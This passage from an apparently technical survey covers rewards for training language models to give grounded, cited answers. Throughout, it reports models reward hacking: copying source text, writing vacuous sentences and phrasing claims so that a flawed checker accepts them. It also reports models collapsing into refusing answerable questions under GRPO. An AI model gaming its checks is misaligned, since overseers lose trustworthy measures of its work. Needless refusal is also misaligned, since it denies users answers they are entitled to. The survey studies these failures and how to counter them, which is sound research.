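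Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut. Its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." These earned a reward of 99.8, with an exact match of 0.5. The copy share was 4.6%, so anyone monitoring only for copying would have thought the run was going well.

The usual defence against reward hacking is a KL penalty, which is the distance between the trained model's word probabilities and the original model's, multiplied by a weight, β. The plain GRPO run left this penalty out. With β at 0.04, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and less informative.

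A larger β would not solve this. In theory, the best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β at 0.04, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to other answers by about 12. With β at 0.2, the factor is about 1.6. This factor doesn't depend on whether the extra reward came from better writing or from copying, so a stronger penalty suppresses both.

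The copy penalty subtracts the copy share, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. Pham and colleagues set the weight to the gap between copied and authored support in the model's own samples, 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B, so that copying would no longer raise the reward. The model then declined 64.5% of the questions. The reward was still 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most of these refusals as supported. Across all the models and question sets, a judge found that the passages at least partly answered the question in 47.2% of the refusals under this penalty, so many of the refusals were unjustified.

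Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of finished answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Here the preferred answer was the one with the larger share of supported sentences. Copying rose even when the shares of copied text in the two answers of each pair differed by at most two percentage points. Preferring better-supported text was therefore enough to make the model use more of the passages' wording.

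GRPO makes these problems worse because it applies an answer's advantage to every sentence in it. Among the sentences whose likelihood it would change, it would reinforce 75.5% of the grounded ones, barely more than the 72% reported earlier for copied ones, and 58.8% of the vacuous ones.

### Authored-Sentence Credit

The alternative that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit or ASC, changes both what earns reward and what GRPO compares. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

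1. It is authored, not copied.
2. It is not vacuous.
3. The checker gives it a probability of support above 0.5.

A sentence that passes earns the graded credit described in the section on thresholds, which rises from 0 at a probability of 0.5 to 1 at certainty. Any other sentence earns 0. The program then pools the sentences from all the answers to a question and standardises their credits together:

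advantage = (sentence's credit − mean credit of all sentences) / standard deviation of those credits

The example below has a group of two answers instead of the usual eight. Every sentence in answer 1 is supported, but only half of those in answer 2 are, so under the ordinary reward GRPO gives answer 1 an advantage of 1 and answer 2 an advantage of −1.

| Answer | Sentence | Credit | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, ASC |
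|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Construction of the Eiffel Tower began in January 1887 and ended in March 1889. | 0 (copied) | 1 | −0.81 |
| 1 | The Eiffel Tower was completed. | 0 (vacuous) | 1 | −0.81 |
| 1 | Building it took just over two years. | 0.85 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 2 | Work on the tower finished in March 1889. | 0.99 | −1 | 1.37 |
| 2 | Its first coat of paint was blue. | 0 (unsupported) | −1 | −0.81 |

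GRPO reinforces the copied and vacuous sentences and discourages the well-supported one in answer 2. ASC does the reverse.

Under ASC, a shortcut can never rank above a credited sentence. Credits can't go below 0, and every sentence that fails a test gets 0. The program subtracts the same mean from every credit in the group and divides by the same positive number, which preserves their order. A failing sentence therefore has the lowest advantage in the group, and that advantage is negative if any sentence earns credit. If none does, all the advantages are zero, so the method, like DR Tulu's rubrics against copying, works only when some answers in the group are better than others.

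The guarantee covers only the sentences a model writes. It doesn't penalise leaving out a fact, and a close paraphrase counts as authored. However, ASC removes one incentive to stop early, because the marker that ends an answer gets an advantage of zero. Under the ordinary reward, deleting an unsupported sentence raises the advantage of every other sentence, much as omitting a weak sentence raises GenProve's content term.

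### Results in 20 settings

Pham and colleagues trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. They compared ASC with GRPO plus a KL penalty, with the copy penalty, and with a sentence reward that scores each sentence for support but does not test whether it is copied or vacuous. All the methods, including ASC, used the same KL penalty.

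Across the 20 settings, ASC lowered the share of authored sentences without support in the passages by a median of 38%, as measured by a judge not used in training. The number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by 46%, as measured by another held-out checker. The table shows averages over the five sets for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Training | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Words | Refusals |
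|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 97 | 4.9% |
| KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 83 | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 29 | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 92 | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 109 | 0.2% |

With the copy penalty, the model made few mistakes because it declined to answer four out of five questions. The error rate alone would make the penalty look good, but counting supported sentences reveals how little the model answered.

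ASC's lead over the sentence reward is less clear-cut. On the other three models, the sentence reward had a lower average error rate than ASC. Pham and colleagues exclude a method from their ranking in any setting where it takes a shortcut, which includes raising the copy share by more than three percentage points. The sentence reward raised it by a median of 3.8 points. If the limit were ten points, ASC would have the lowest error rate in only 8 of the 20 settings, instead of 18. The stronger argument for ASC is that it wrote more supported sentences of its own than the untrained model in every setting, and its answers didn't get emptier.

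Two human annotators confirmed the direction of the improvement on a small sample. For each of 250 how-and-why questions, they labelled one authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version, without knowing which model had written which. They found 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of ASC's, a relative drop of 25%. Under the automatic judge, the unsupported share of all authored sentences in that setting fell from 27.9% to 17.4%, a relative drop of 38%, so the automatic figures may overstate the gain somewhat.

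Whole answers improved less than individual sentences. Annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs, preferred the untrained model's in 12, and rated the rest as ties. That difference could be due to chance. Two language models acting as judges rated ASC and the untrained model about equal. They preferred ASC to the KL and copy penalties by wider margins.

### What each part contributes

The team also changed one part of ASC at a time on Qwen3.5-9B. The figures are averages over the five sets of questions.

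| Version | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Vacuous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% |
| No copy test | 2.5% | 2.6 | 33.3% | 11.2% |
| No vacuity test | 4.0% | 2.9 | 21.3% | 19.1% |
| One advantage per answer | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25.1% | 18.3% |
| Binary credit | 3.5% | 3.0 | 20.9% | 12.8% |

Without the copy test, copying rose above the untrained model's 28.1%. Without the vacuity test, the error rate on specialist questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. Giving each answer a single advantage value produced more text but also more errors.

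Switching from graded to binary credit barely changed copying or vacuity, so graded credit seems to help by favouring sentences to which the checker assigns higher confidence, not by preventing either shortcut. The benefit is modest. The gap between graded and binary credit is only slightly larger than the difference between the two training runs of full ASC, which averaged 3.1% and 2.7%.

A model trained against a copy test might learn to copy just under half of each sentence. Pham and colleagues looked for this but found that 9.2% of ASC's authored sentences had a copy share between 0.4 and 0.5, compared with 11.3% of the untrained model's. Close paraphrases were also rarer in 17 of the 20 settings.

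ASC makes models less likely to refuse when the passages lack the answer. The untrained models refused only about one question in twenty, but when they did, the passages usually lacked the answer. After ASC training, the models answered most of the questions they had rightly refused before, and the judge tended to prefer the earlier refusals. Another part of the reward has to teach models when to refuse. The team trained each rival method only once and tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

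### Rewarding detail and relevance

Rewards for factual accuracy can fail in similar ways even when the model has no sources to copy. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer questions from memory. A program split each answer into claims and checked them by web search. Precision is the share of claims that the search results support, and a model can raise it by making fewer claims, since one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. Their reward therefore has three terms:

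reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × B

T is the number of claims, and F is the number of those claims that are supported. B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and overall quality count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

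| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone leads to much shorter answers, but in this comparison the number of supported claims rose. The "+ 1" in the formula may explain why. They added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also discourages very short answers, because an answer whose only claim is correct earns just 0.5, while one with ten correct claims out of ten earns 0.91.

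The answers instead lost relevance. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail made this worse, since general facts are easy to get right. The judge's comparison restored relevance. It would also penalise an empty answer, which should lose to almost any answer with content.

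*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, by Si, Zhao and colleagues, instead tests whether a long answer contains the information the question needs. Their method, CANOE, trains on 10,000 synthetic questions with short answers that a program can check. When they rewarded only the short answer, the model learned to copy a phrase from the passage whatever the task. Asked to summarise an article about comedy clubs, it wrote "Comedy clubs." GPT-4o scored the quality of the trained model's long texts at 23.5%, down from 64.3% before training.

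CANOE makes the model write a long answer and then a short one. To score the long answer, the program substitutes it for the source passage and gives the model the question again. The long answer gets 1 point if the model can still give the correct short answer, and 0 otherwise. A correct short answer adds another point, and correct formatting adds a third. For a question about where Super Mario comes from, "Super Mario originated from Japan" passes, while "Super Mario comes from a country" should fail.

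With this reward, the quality score rose to 79.7%. The share of texts in which a checker found every statement supported also rose on all three long-form tasks, by 6 to 10 percentage points for Llama-3-8B. The test guards against empty texts, but a copied sentence containing the answer passes as easily as an original one. It also checks only the fact the question asks for, so a designer would still need to check that the other statements are supported.

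### The case for copying

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) deliberately train models to copy more. They start from the same observation as Pham and colleagues. On 839 questions answered by six models, the models that copied more wrote fewer unsupported statements. Copying also lets readers find the evidence by searching the source for the copied words.

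A large model was prompted to write answers in several ways. Some prompts asked it to select source sentences and put them in order, or to join them with short transitions. In another setup, one copy of the model revised an answer while a second gave feedback on copying, relevance and fluency. Automatic checks and a judge selected the best answers, and smaller models were trained with DPO to prefer these to ordinary answers, using only 365 questions.

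In the main test, FaithEval, the model reads passages that contradict common knowledge, and an answer is correct if it follows the passage. The trained Llama-3-8B scored 92.8%, against 80.2% for the best rival method, and the trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.6%, against 68.1%. Training also helped with unaltered passages, raising average accuracy on the harder questions of another benchmark from 84.5% to 94.4%.

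Copying accounts for only part of these gains. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval, though Long and colleagues tested on FaithEval questions they hadn't trained on. They also added the correct final answer to the preferred response and wrong answers to some of the rejected ones. Without this step, accuracy on a different benchmark often fell close to the untrained model's. Leaving out the copied answers also made results worse.

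The model's copying was also selective. Long and colleagues compare it with a method that reproduced nearly the whole passage. On one measure of whether an answer contained the correct text, that method scored 17.9% and their model scored 37.2%. Copying helped most when the evidence was explicit, since a passage that only implies an answer has no sentence to copy. On medical questions where experts readily agreed on the answer, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 86.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 76.8% to 84.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Where the experts at first disagreed, it rose by about two points for one model and fell by about one for the other.

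The two teams agree that copied text is more reliably supported, but they want different things from a model. Long and colleagues mostly test whether the model chose the answer given in the passage, and copying helps by stopping it from substituting what it remembers. Pham and colleagues ask whether readers can trust what the model writes in its own words. Quotation is better for a contract clause, a drug dose or a legal definition, because the exact wording matters. When a question requires comparing passages or drawing a conclusion, quotation leaves that work to the reader. Quotation also reproduces the source's mistakes, so a model that copied the old guidebook would still give the Eiffel Tower's height as 324 metres.

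Even a system designed to quote needs a content term in its reward to make it choose the right passages and enough of them. Pham and colleagues suggest that a plain support reward is enough when the goal is quotation, but in their own results plain GRPO produced 14-word answers that often missed the expected facts.

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) measured this trade-off with human raters, who compared answers ranging from bare extracts to free summaries. Perceived usefulness more than tripled from the extracts to the free summaries, while the share of text covered by citations fell by more than half. Raters also took three times as long to check a cited sentence in the free summaries as in answers built from quotations.

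### What carries over to citations

Pham and colleagues' prompt forbids citation markers, and their reward checks each sentence against all the passages together. Their experiments therefore don't show what happens when a model has to cite.

There is direct evidence that copying makes citations easier to get right. The human ratings in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* suggest this, and Gao and colleagues got nearly perfect citation scores by quoting the top search result. If "supported" means supported by the cited passage, the formula for copying also applies to a citation term, because it only splits an average into two groups, copied sentences and authored ones. The gap between the groups may be wider for citations, since an authored sentence often draws on several passages and the model has to cite all of them.

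We can only infer how far training would exploit this gap in a composite reward. In the earlier example, raising the copied share from 0.4 to 0.7 adds 0.033 to the citation score. With equal weights on content and citations, the extra copying raises the total reward as long as it lowers the content score by less than 0.033. A content term that checks for expected facts should penalise vacuous and very short answers, which leave those facts out. It protects much less against copying, because a copied sentence can contain the right fact.

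A designer could adapt ASC by checking each sentence against the passages it cites and giving no credit to sentences without a citation. The copy test should still compare each sentence with every retrieved passage, or the model could copy from one passage and cite another that says the same thing. Where readers need exact wording, the program could exempt text in quotation marks from the copy test, but it would then have to limit how much of an answer is quoted. Pham and colleagues have not tested this version, so a designer who tries it should track copy share, answer length, vacuous sentences and refusals separately from the reward.

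## When the sources do not contain the answer

Suppose a user asks who designed the Eiffel Tower's lifts, and the retrieved passages give only the tower's dates and height. The best response is to refuse, but a reward for content and citations favours answering. A guess from memory might match the reference answer. The model can also add that construction ended in March 1889 and cite the passage that gives the date, which earns citation points without helping the user. A refusal states no facts and cites nothing, so it earns no reward.

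### When answering pays

A designer can offset this by rewarding refusals. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal 0.4. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p on average, which is more than refusing earns when p exceeds 0.4. If tidy citations earn another 0.2 whether or not the answer is right, answering earns more than refusing when p exceeds 0.2.

| Citation reward | Average for answering | Refusing | Answering pays above |
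|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 for any answer | p + 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 for right answers only | 1.2p | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 for finding the right passages, even when refusing | p + 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

Rewarding citations only when the answer is right raises the threshold from 0.20 to 0.33. It stays below 0.40 because a right answer is now worth 1.2. If correctness earned 0.8 and citations 0.2, the threshold would return to 0.40. The last row follows *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026), which rewards a search agent for retrieving the passages it needs. The agent earns that bonus whether it answers or refuses, so the bonus doesn't affect the choice.

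The table assumes that qualifying citations always earn the full 0.2 and that training finds the choice with the highest average reward. It also counts a lucky guess as right, because comparing the model's answer with a reference answer doesn't show where the model's answer came from.

Penalising wrong answers has a similar effect. Yang and colleagues give 1 for a right answer, 0 for refusing an answerable question and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, answering has an expected reward of p − λ(1 − p), which is better than refusing when p exceeds λ / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5.

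### Training without a reward for refusing

Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to search, rewarding only answers that matched the reference. They tested it on questions whose supporting passages they had removed. Within 100 steps, the share it refused to answer fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% across three training runs. *BAPO* (2026) likewise reports that search agents trained by reinforcement learning almost never answer "I don't know".

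*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that fail in opposite directions. ARENA's reward does not account for missing evidence, while TrustAlign trains on preferred and rejected answers, including examples of when to refuse. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, in percent.

| Training | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
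| None | 89.5 | 60.8 |
| ARENA | 90.5 | 38.7 |
| TrustAlign | 11.5 | 96.6 |
| GRACE | 91.6 | 66.2 |

GRACE gives a response 0.5 for the right format and another 1 for correctly judging whether the passages are sufficient. If the judgement is wrong, the response gets only the 0.5 for format. If the passages are sufficient and the model says so, it gets more for quoting the key evidence and answering correctly. This extra reward still favours answering somewhat. If it adds up to 1, judging the passages sufficient has the higher expected reward whenever the probability that they are sufficient is above one third.

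### Why a small reward for refusing can take over

GRPO can make a model refuse far more often than these thresholds imply. Yang and colleagues proved that the size of the penalty cancels in any group that contains only wrong answers and refusals, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of six wrong answers and two refusals, for example, each refusal gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, no matter how much higher the reward for refusing is.

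In one experiment, wrong answers carried a penalty of 0.1, so answering should have earned more reward on average than refusing whenever the chance of being right exceeded 9%. But within 50 training steps, the model was refusing 61 to 79% of answerable questions. Subtracting the group mean from the rewards without dividing by the standard deviation made the size of the penalty matter again.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "abstention trap". They trained models to answer from memory, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, groups with only wrong answers and refusals, where refusing earned the higher reward, outnumbered the other groups that could teach the model when to refuse. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Qwen2.5-7B's refusals rose from 32.5% to 83.0% and its accuracy fell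 from 23.0% to 11.9%. In a run with small batches, Llama-3.1-8B eventually refused every question, which made all rewards equal and stopped learning.

One remedy rewards a refusal only if none of the answers in the group sampled for that question is right. Otherwise, a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a plain correctness reward, which scores refusals no higher than wrong answers. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 42.7% and wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 16.7%. When the whole first stage used the plain reward, the model stopped refusing and never started again, because GRPO can't reinforce a response that the model no longer produces.

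The same three-level reward worked better when the model had sources. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved passages on four sets of questions. Training with this reward raised average accuracy from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8%. A reward that treated refusals as wrong produced higher accuracy, 52.2%, but 47.7% of answers were wrong, so a designer has to decide how many right answers to give up for fewer wrong ones.

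### Ground-GRPO

In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) combine rewards for correctness, citations and refusals. Their method, Ground-GRPO, trains the model first to answer and then to refuse.

The first stage uses 300 questions that the supplied documents can answer. Each statement containing an expected answer earns 0.5. It earns another 0.5 if its citation is correct and loses 0.5 if the citation is wrong, so a correct fact with a bad citation earns nothing. Statements without an expected answer earn nothing for their citations. Format points are added to these rewards, but an answer in the wrong format gets no content or citation reward.

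The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable from the documents. The model gets a reward of 0.85 to 1 for refusing an unanswerable question, depending on how closely its wording matches a standard refusal. On answerable questions, it gets 0.5 for not refusing, in addition to the first-stage rewards.

Suppose the model can write one correct, well-cited statement whenever the documents are sufficient. The reward is then 1.5 for answering an answerable question and about 1 for refusing an unanswerable one, so answering has the higher expected reward when the chance that the question is answerable exceeds 0.4. If the rewards for statements are added together and the model can write three, the threshold falls to 0.22. The reward therefore favors answering despite greater uncertainty when a question has many expected facts.

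Sim and colleagues evaluate the result with TrustScore, the average of three F1 scores:

- Answer correctness measures how many of the expected claims found in the documents appear in the answer. Its precision averages over the questions the model answered, and its recall over those it could have answered.
- Grounded refusal is the average of two F1 scores, one for answering the answerable questions and one for refusing the rest.
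- Grounded citation combines citation precision and recall.

On ELI5, where 20.7% of the test questions are answerable, a model that answers every question still scores 17.15 for grounded refusal. A model that refuses every question scores 44.2 for grounded refusal, but zero for correctness.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B without a reasoning step. The two error rates follow from its answer rates and grounded refusal scores. All figures except TrustScore are percentages.

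| Test set | Answerable | Answered | Answerable but refused | Unanswerable but answered | TrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64 | 71 | 18 | 50 | 68.8 |
| QAMPARI (questions with list answers) | 30 | 53 | 14 | 38 | 44.0 |
| ELI5 | 21 | 34 | 36 | 26 | 54.7 |
| ExpertQA (not used in training) | 31 | 29 | 43 | 16 | 60.9 |

On ExpertQA, the model answered nearly as many questions as were answerable from the documents, but it refused 43% of the answerable ones and answered many that were not. Raising or lowering the reward for refusing would only reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. To reduce both, the model must get better at judging whether the documents contain the answer.

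### What the two stages contribute

Two of the three main models rarely refused to answer after Ground-GRPO training when they didn't reason first. Qwen3-4B answered at least 98% of the questions on ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. Llama-3.1-8B had refused nearly every question before training and answered every one afterwards.

Perhaps these models had almost stopped refusing by the second stage, as in the *KARL* test, leaving GRPO with few refusals to reinforce. Consistent with this, Llama did refuse after Ground-GRPO if it was first trained with supervised fine-tuning on examples distilled from GPT-4. It then answered 57% of the questions on ASQA, 41% on QAMPARI and 34% on ELI5. But its TrustScore on QAMPARI fell from 58.1 after fine-tuning to 47.6 after Ground-GRPO.

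The TrustScore of models that reason before answering rose by an average of 11.5 points, compared with 7.0 for the other models. Sim and colleagues also merged the stages by training only on the second stage's mixture of questions. The table shows the percentage of ExpertQA questions each reasoning model answered, followed by its TrustScore.

| Model | No training | First stage only | Merged | Two stages |
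|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 82.5 / 40.7 | 94.3 / 39.0 | 85.1 / 43.2 | 68.5 / 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.6 / 42.2 | 99.4 / 37.8 | 80.8 / 44.5 | 52.7 / 52.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0 / 27.7 | 98.5 / 28.9 | 97.7 / 30.6 | 45.5 / 47.1 |

Merging the two stages left the answer rates close to their starting points. On the other three test sets, training in two stages beat the merged version in seven of nine comparisons. Sim and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward being noisy when the model has to learn everything at once. The first stage may also help by teaching the format, because a refusal in the wrong format earns no refusal reward. That stage was short, which may be why the reasoning models could still learn to refuse afterwards.

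The penalty for bad citations also affected refusals. Removing it lowered Qwen3-8B's grounded refusal score on QAMPARI from 67.96 to 22.78, the same score a model would get by answering every question. Without the penalty, a correct fact earns 0.5 even with a wrong citation, which raises the expected reward for answering.

Some refusals contradict the model's own reasoning. When asked who has scored the most goals in world football, one model settled on Josef Bican, with 805, in its reasoning, but then answered that it had found nothing in the search results. Adding a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the final decision improved their consistency by 8% on average but lowered TrustScore by 1.2%.

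### A refusal reward for each question

*To Answer or to Abstain* trains search agents and sets a different refusal reward for each question. A version of the agent trained without refusals first attempts every training question several times, which gives an estimate of p. The basic reward for refusing is then:

refusal reward = 1 − p^γ

A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and estimates of p below 0.05 count as 0.05. Lowering the exponent γ, called "courage" in the paper, makes the agent more willing to answer. If p is 0.25, refusing earns 0.75 with γ at 1, but only 0.24 with γ at 0.2. Answering has the higher expected reward when p exceeds 0.5 with γ at 1, or about 0.25 with γ at 0.2. The program lowers the reward for refusing if the agent refuses more often than the estimates of p imply, and raises it if the agent refuses less often.

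The agent's reward also includes the separately standardised citation terms described earlier, with coverage weighted three times as heavily as redundancy. The judge, GPT-oss-120b, measures coverage by counting how many of the facts needed for the answer appear in the cited documents. An agent that cites every retrieved document can therefore get full coverage, but it loses points for redundancy.

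A refusal with no citations earns no coverage reward. Suppose half the responses in a group are refusals without citations, and the other half are wrong answers with full coverage and no redundancy. With the published weights of 2 for the outcome and 3 for coverage, the wrong answers get an advantage of 1 and the refusals get −1, so the citation reward would override the reward for refusing. The answer format allows citations in a refusal, so the agent could avoid losing the coverage reward by listing the evidence it found.

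The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average results across three sets of questions after supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 example searches. Figures are percentages, and precision is the share of attempted answers that were right.

| Refusal reward | Right | Refused | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 | 55.9 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 | 64.9 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9 | 33.8 | 19.3 | 70.8 |
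| Per question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 | 66.2 |
| Per question, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 15.9 | 73.8 |

With γ at 0.2, the agent gave about as many wrong answers as with a fixed reward of 0.2, but its share of right answers was four points higher. At higher refusal rates, setting the reward separately for each question made less difference.

Without supervised fine-tuning, a fixed refusal reward of 0.05 led the agent to refuse 99.9% of questions. An agent maximizing expected reward would have answered whenever its chance of being right exceeded 5%. The cancellation that Yang and colleagues proved probably explains the excess refusals, since an untrained search agent produces many groups without a right answer. With the per-question reward and γ at 0.2, an agent also trained without supervised fine-tuning refused 24.6% of questions and answered 45.9% correctly.

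### Comparing over-refusal

For the fine-tuned search agent, the per-question reward with γ at 0.2 raised refusals by 18 points and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. If training otherwise left its answers unchanged, about one in eight of the extra refusals replaced a right answer. With the fixed reward of 0.2, more than one in four did. The closest equivalent for Ground-GRPO is the share of refusals on questions the documents could answer, which for Qwen3-8B was 8% on QAMPARI, 11% on ELI5, 19% on ExpertQA and 39% on ASQA.

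These figures don't show that either method is more cautious overall. A question can be answerable from the documents and still be too hard for the model, so some of Ground-GRPO's unnecessary refusals replaced wrong answers. The search study doesn't report whether the agent had found enough evidence when it refused, so some of the agent's refusals may have been right even where a guess would have been correct.

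Asking a model the same question with and without the evidence shows whether it refuses because the evidence is missing or because it is cautious in general. Yang and colleagues found that the models they tested this way refused only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing. Zhao and colleagues build similar contrasts into their training data by replacing supporting passages with related ones that lack the answer. They keep the number of passages the same so that the model can't use it to decide whether to refuse.

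## Testing the trained model

Reinforcement learning optimises the reward, so the reward usually rises whether or not the answers improve. To find out whether they did, a designer has to measure things that training did not optimise. The three steps below each use the same questions before and after reinforcement learning.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score the answers with a different checker, and have people rate a sample | Gains that only the training checker reports | Errors that both checkers make, and facts the answers leave out |
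| Track what the reward ignores, such as length and copying | Shortcuts such as padding, copying and refusing | Mistakes in answers that look normal |
| Swap the citations or change the sources | Citations that the model did not rely on | Mistakes in the sources themselves |

### Why the training checker can't grade the result

Suppose a checker accepts every supported sentence and 10% of unsupported ones. If 60% of a model's sentences are supported, its score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. Training could raise the score to 0.91 by making 90% of the sentences supported. It could also do so with only 60% supported, by teaching the model to phrase unsupported sentences so that the checker accepts 77.5% of them. Because both outcomes get the same score, a final test that uses the training checker can't show which one occurred.

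*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the gap between a flawed checker's score and an exact score on a task where the model explains a decision by citing the features behind it. After 150 training steps with one flawed checker, the checker's score was 0.940, while the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised it to 0.871 on average. In one explanation from late in training, the model cited eight features when only three mattered, and this satisfied the flawed checker.

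*RSAT*, the study of citations to table cells, used the same entailment model to reward support and to test it. The paper acknowledges the circularity. One of its two defences is that support fell from about 0.97 to 0.12 and 0.03 when the team removed the support term from the reward. The paper argues that a model merely gaming the checker would not have depended so heavily on that term.

But the support term also rewards gaming the checker. One model could learn to cite the right cells, and another could learn which cells and phrasings the checker wrongly accepts. Without the term, training would reward neither skill, and both models would score low. The collapse therefore shows that the term changed the models' behaviour, but not whether they learned to cite correctly or to game the checker.

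The second defence is that answers improved along with citations, by 0.09 in F1 on average, but this doesn't show that the citations improved. The two largest models' answers improved about as much when the reward had no support term. Without it, their F1 rose from 0.576 to 0.635 and from 0.555 to 0.638, compared with 0.619 and 0.647 under the full reward.

The paper calls for people to check 50 to 100 examples. If they found 97 of 100 randomly chosen steps supported, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 92% to 99%. A sample of that size would be enough to rule out the 23% measured after fine-tuning, but not to distinguish 97% from 93%.

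### Held-out checkers

A held-out checker is one that was not used in the reward. A model that has learned to exploit the reward checker's mistakes is less likely to fool a held-out checker, so a growing gap between the two checkers' scores is a warning sign.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked this gap every 25 training iterations on medical and science questions, comparing the training checker with a panel of reference judges. The two diverged most clearly when the checker was GPT-4o-mini, which had agreed with the panel's majority 76 to 82% of the time before training. There was less reward hacking with the stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, which had agreed 92% of the time, but the panel kept rejecting some of the criteria that checker newly marked as met.

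The same held-out checker has to score every version of the model, because support rates from different checkers aren't comparable. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had a support rate of 86.1% and a medical entailment model had a rate of 54.0%, but training with GPT-4o-mini as the checker produced worse answers.

A held-out checker can also share the training checker's mistakes. If both favour sentences that repeat the source's wording, copying will raise both scores. Adding checkers helps less than their number implies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), cited in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), argues that correlated errors undermine panels of language-model judges.

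### How far checkers agree with people

On ordinary answers, good checkers agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators gave the same label to 87.8% of 49 claims, and several language models agreed with one of the annotators on 80.4 to 90.2% of 102 claims. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o-mini made five kinds of judgement about citations. Its agreement with the majority of three annotators was 0.79 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

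Human judges make mistakes too. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) found that GPT-4o and human judges disagreed mostly about partial support. Another person who reviewed the disagreements sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge. Some judges had overlooked a statement in the middle of a passage. Others had marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage didn't support it at all, perhaps because they already knew the fact.

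A checker can agree with people less often once a model has trained against it, because training rewards the answers that the checker wrongly accepts. People should therefore label sentences from both the original model and the trained one. They should see the sentences in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one. Two people should rate each sentence so that the report can include how often they disagree. In the blind test of Authored-Sentence Credit, human raters also found an improvement, but a smaller one than the automatic judge had found.

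### Why general reward models are poor substitutes

A designer without human raters might use an off-the-shelf reward model trained on people's preferences between answers of all kinds. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues tested several of these models on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers based on given passages. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the better answer higher, where guessing would get 50%.

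| Reward model | Training pairs | When refusing was right | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-2 20B | 2,400,000 | 31.2 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Skywork 8B | 80,000 | 8.0 | 59.4 |
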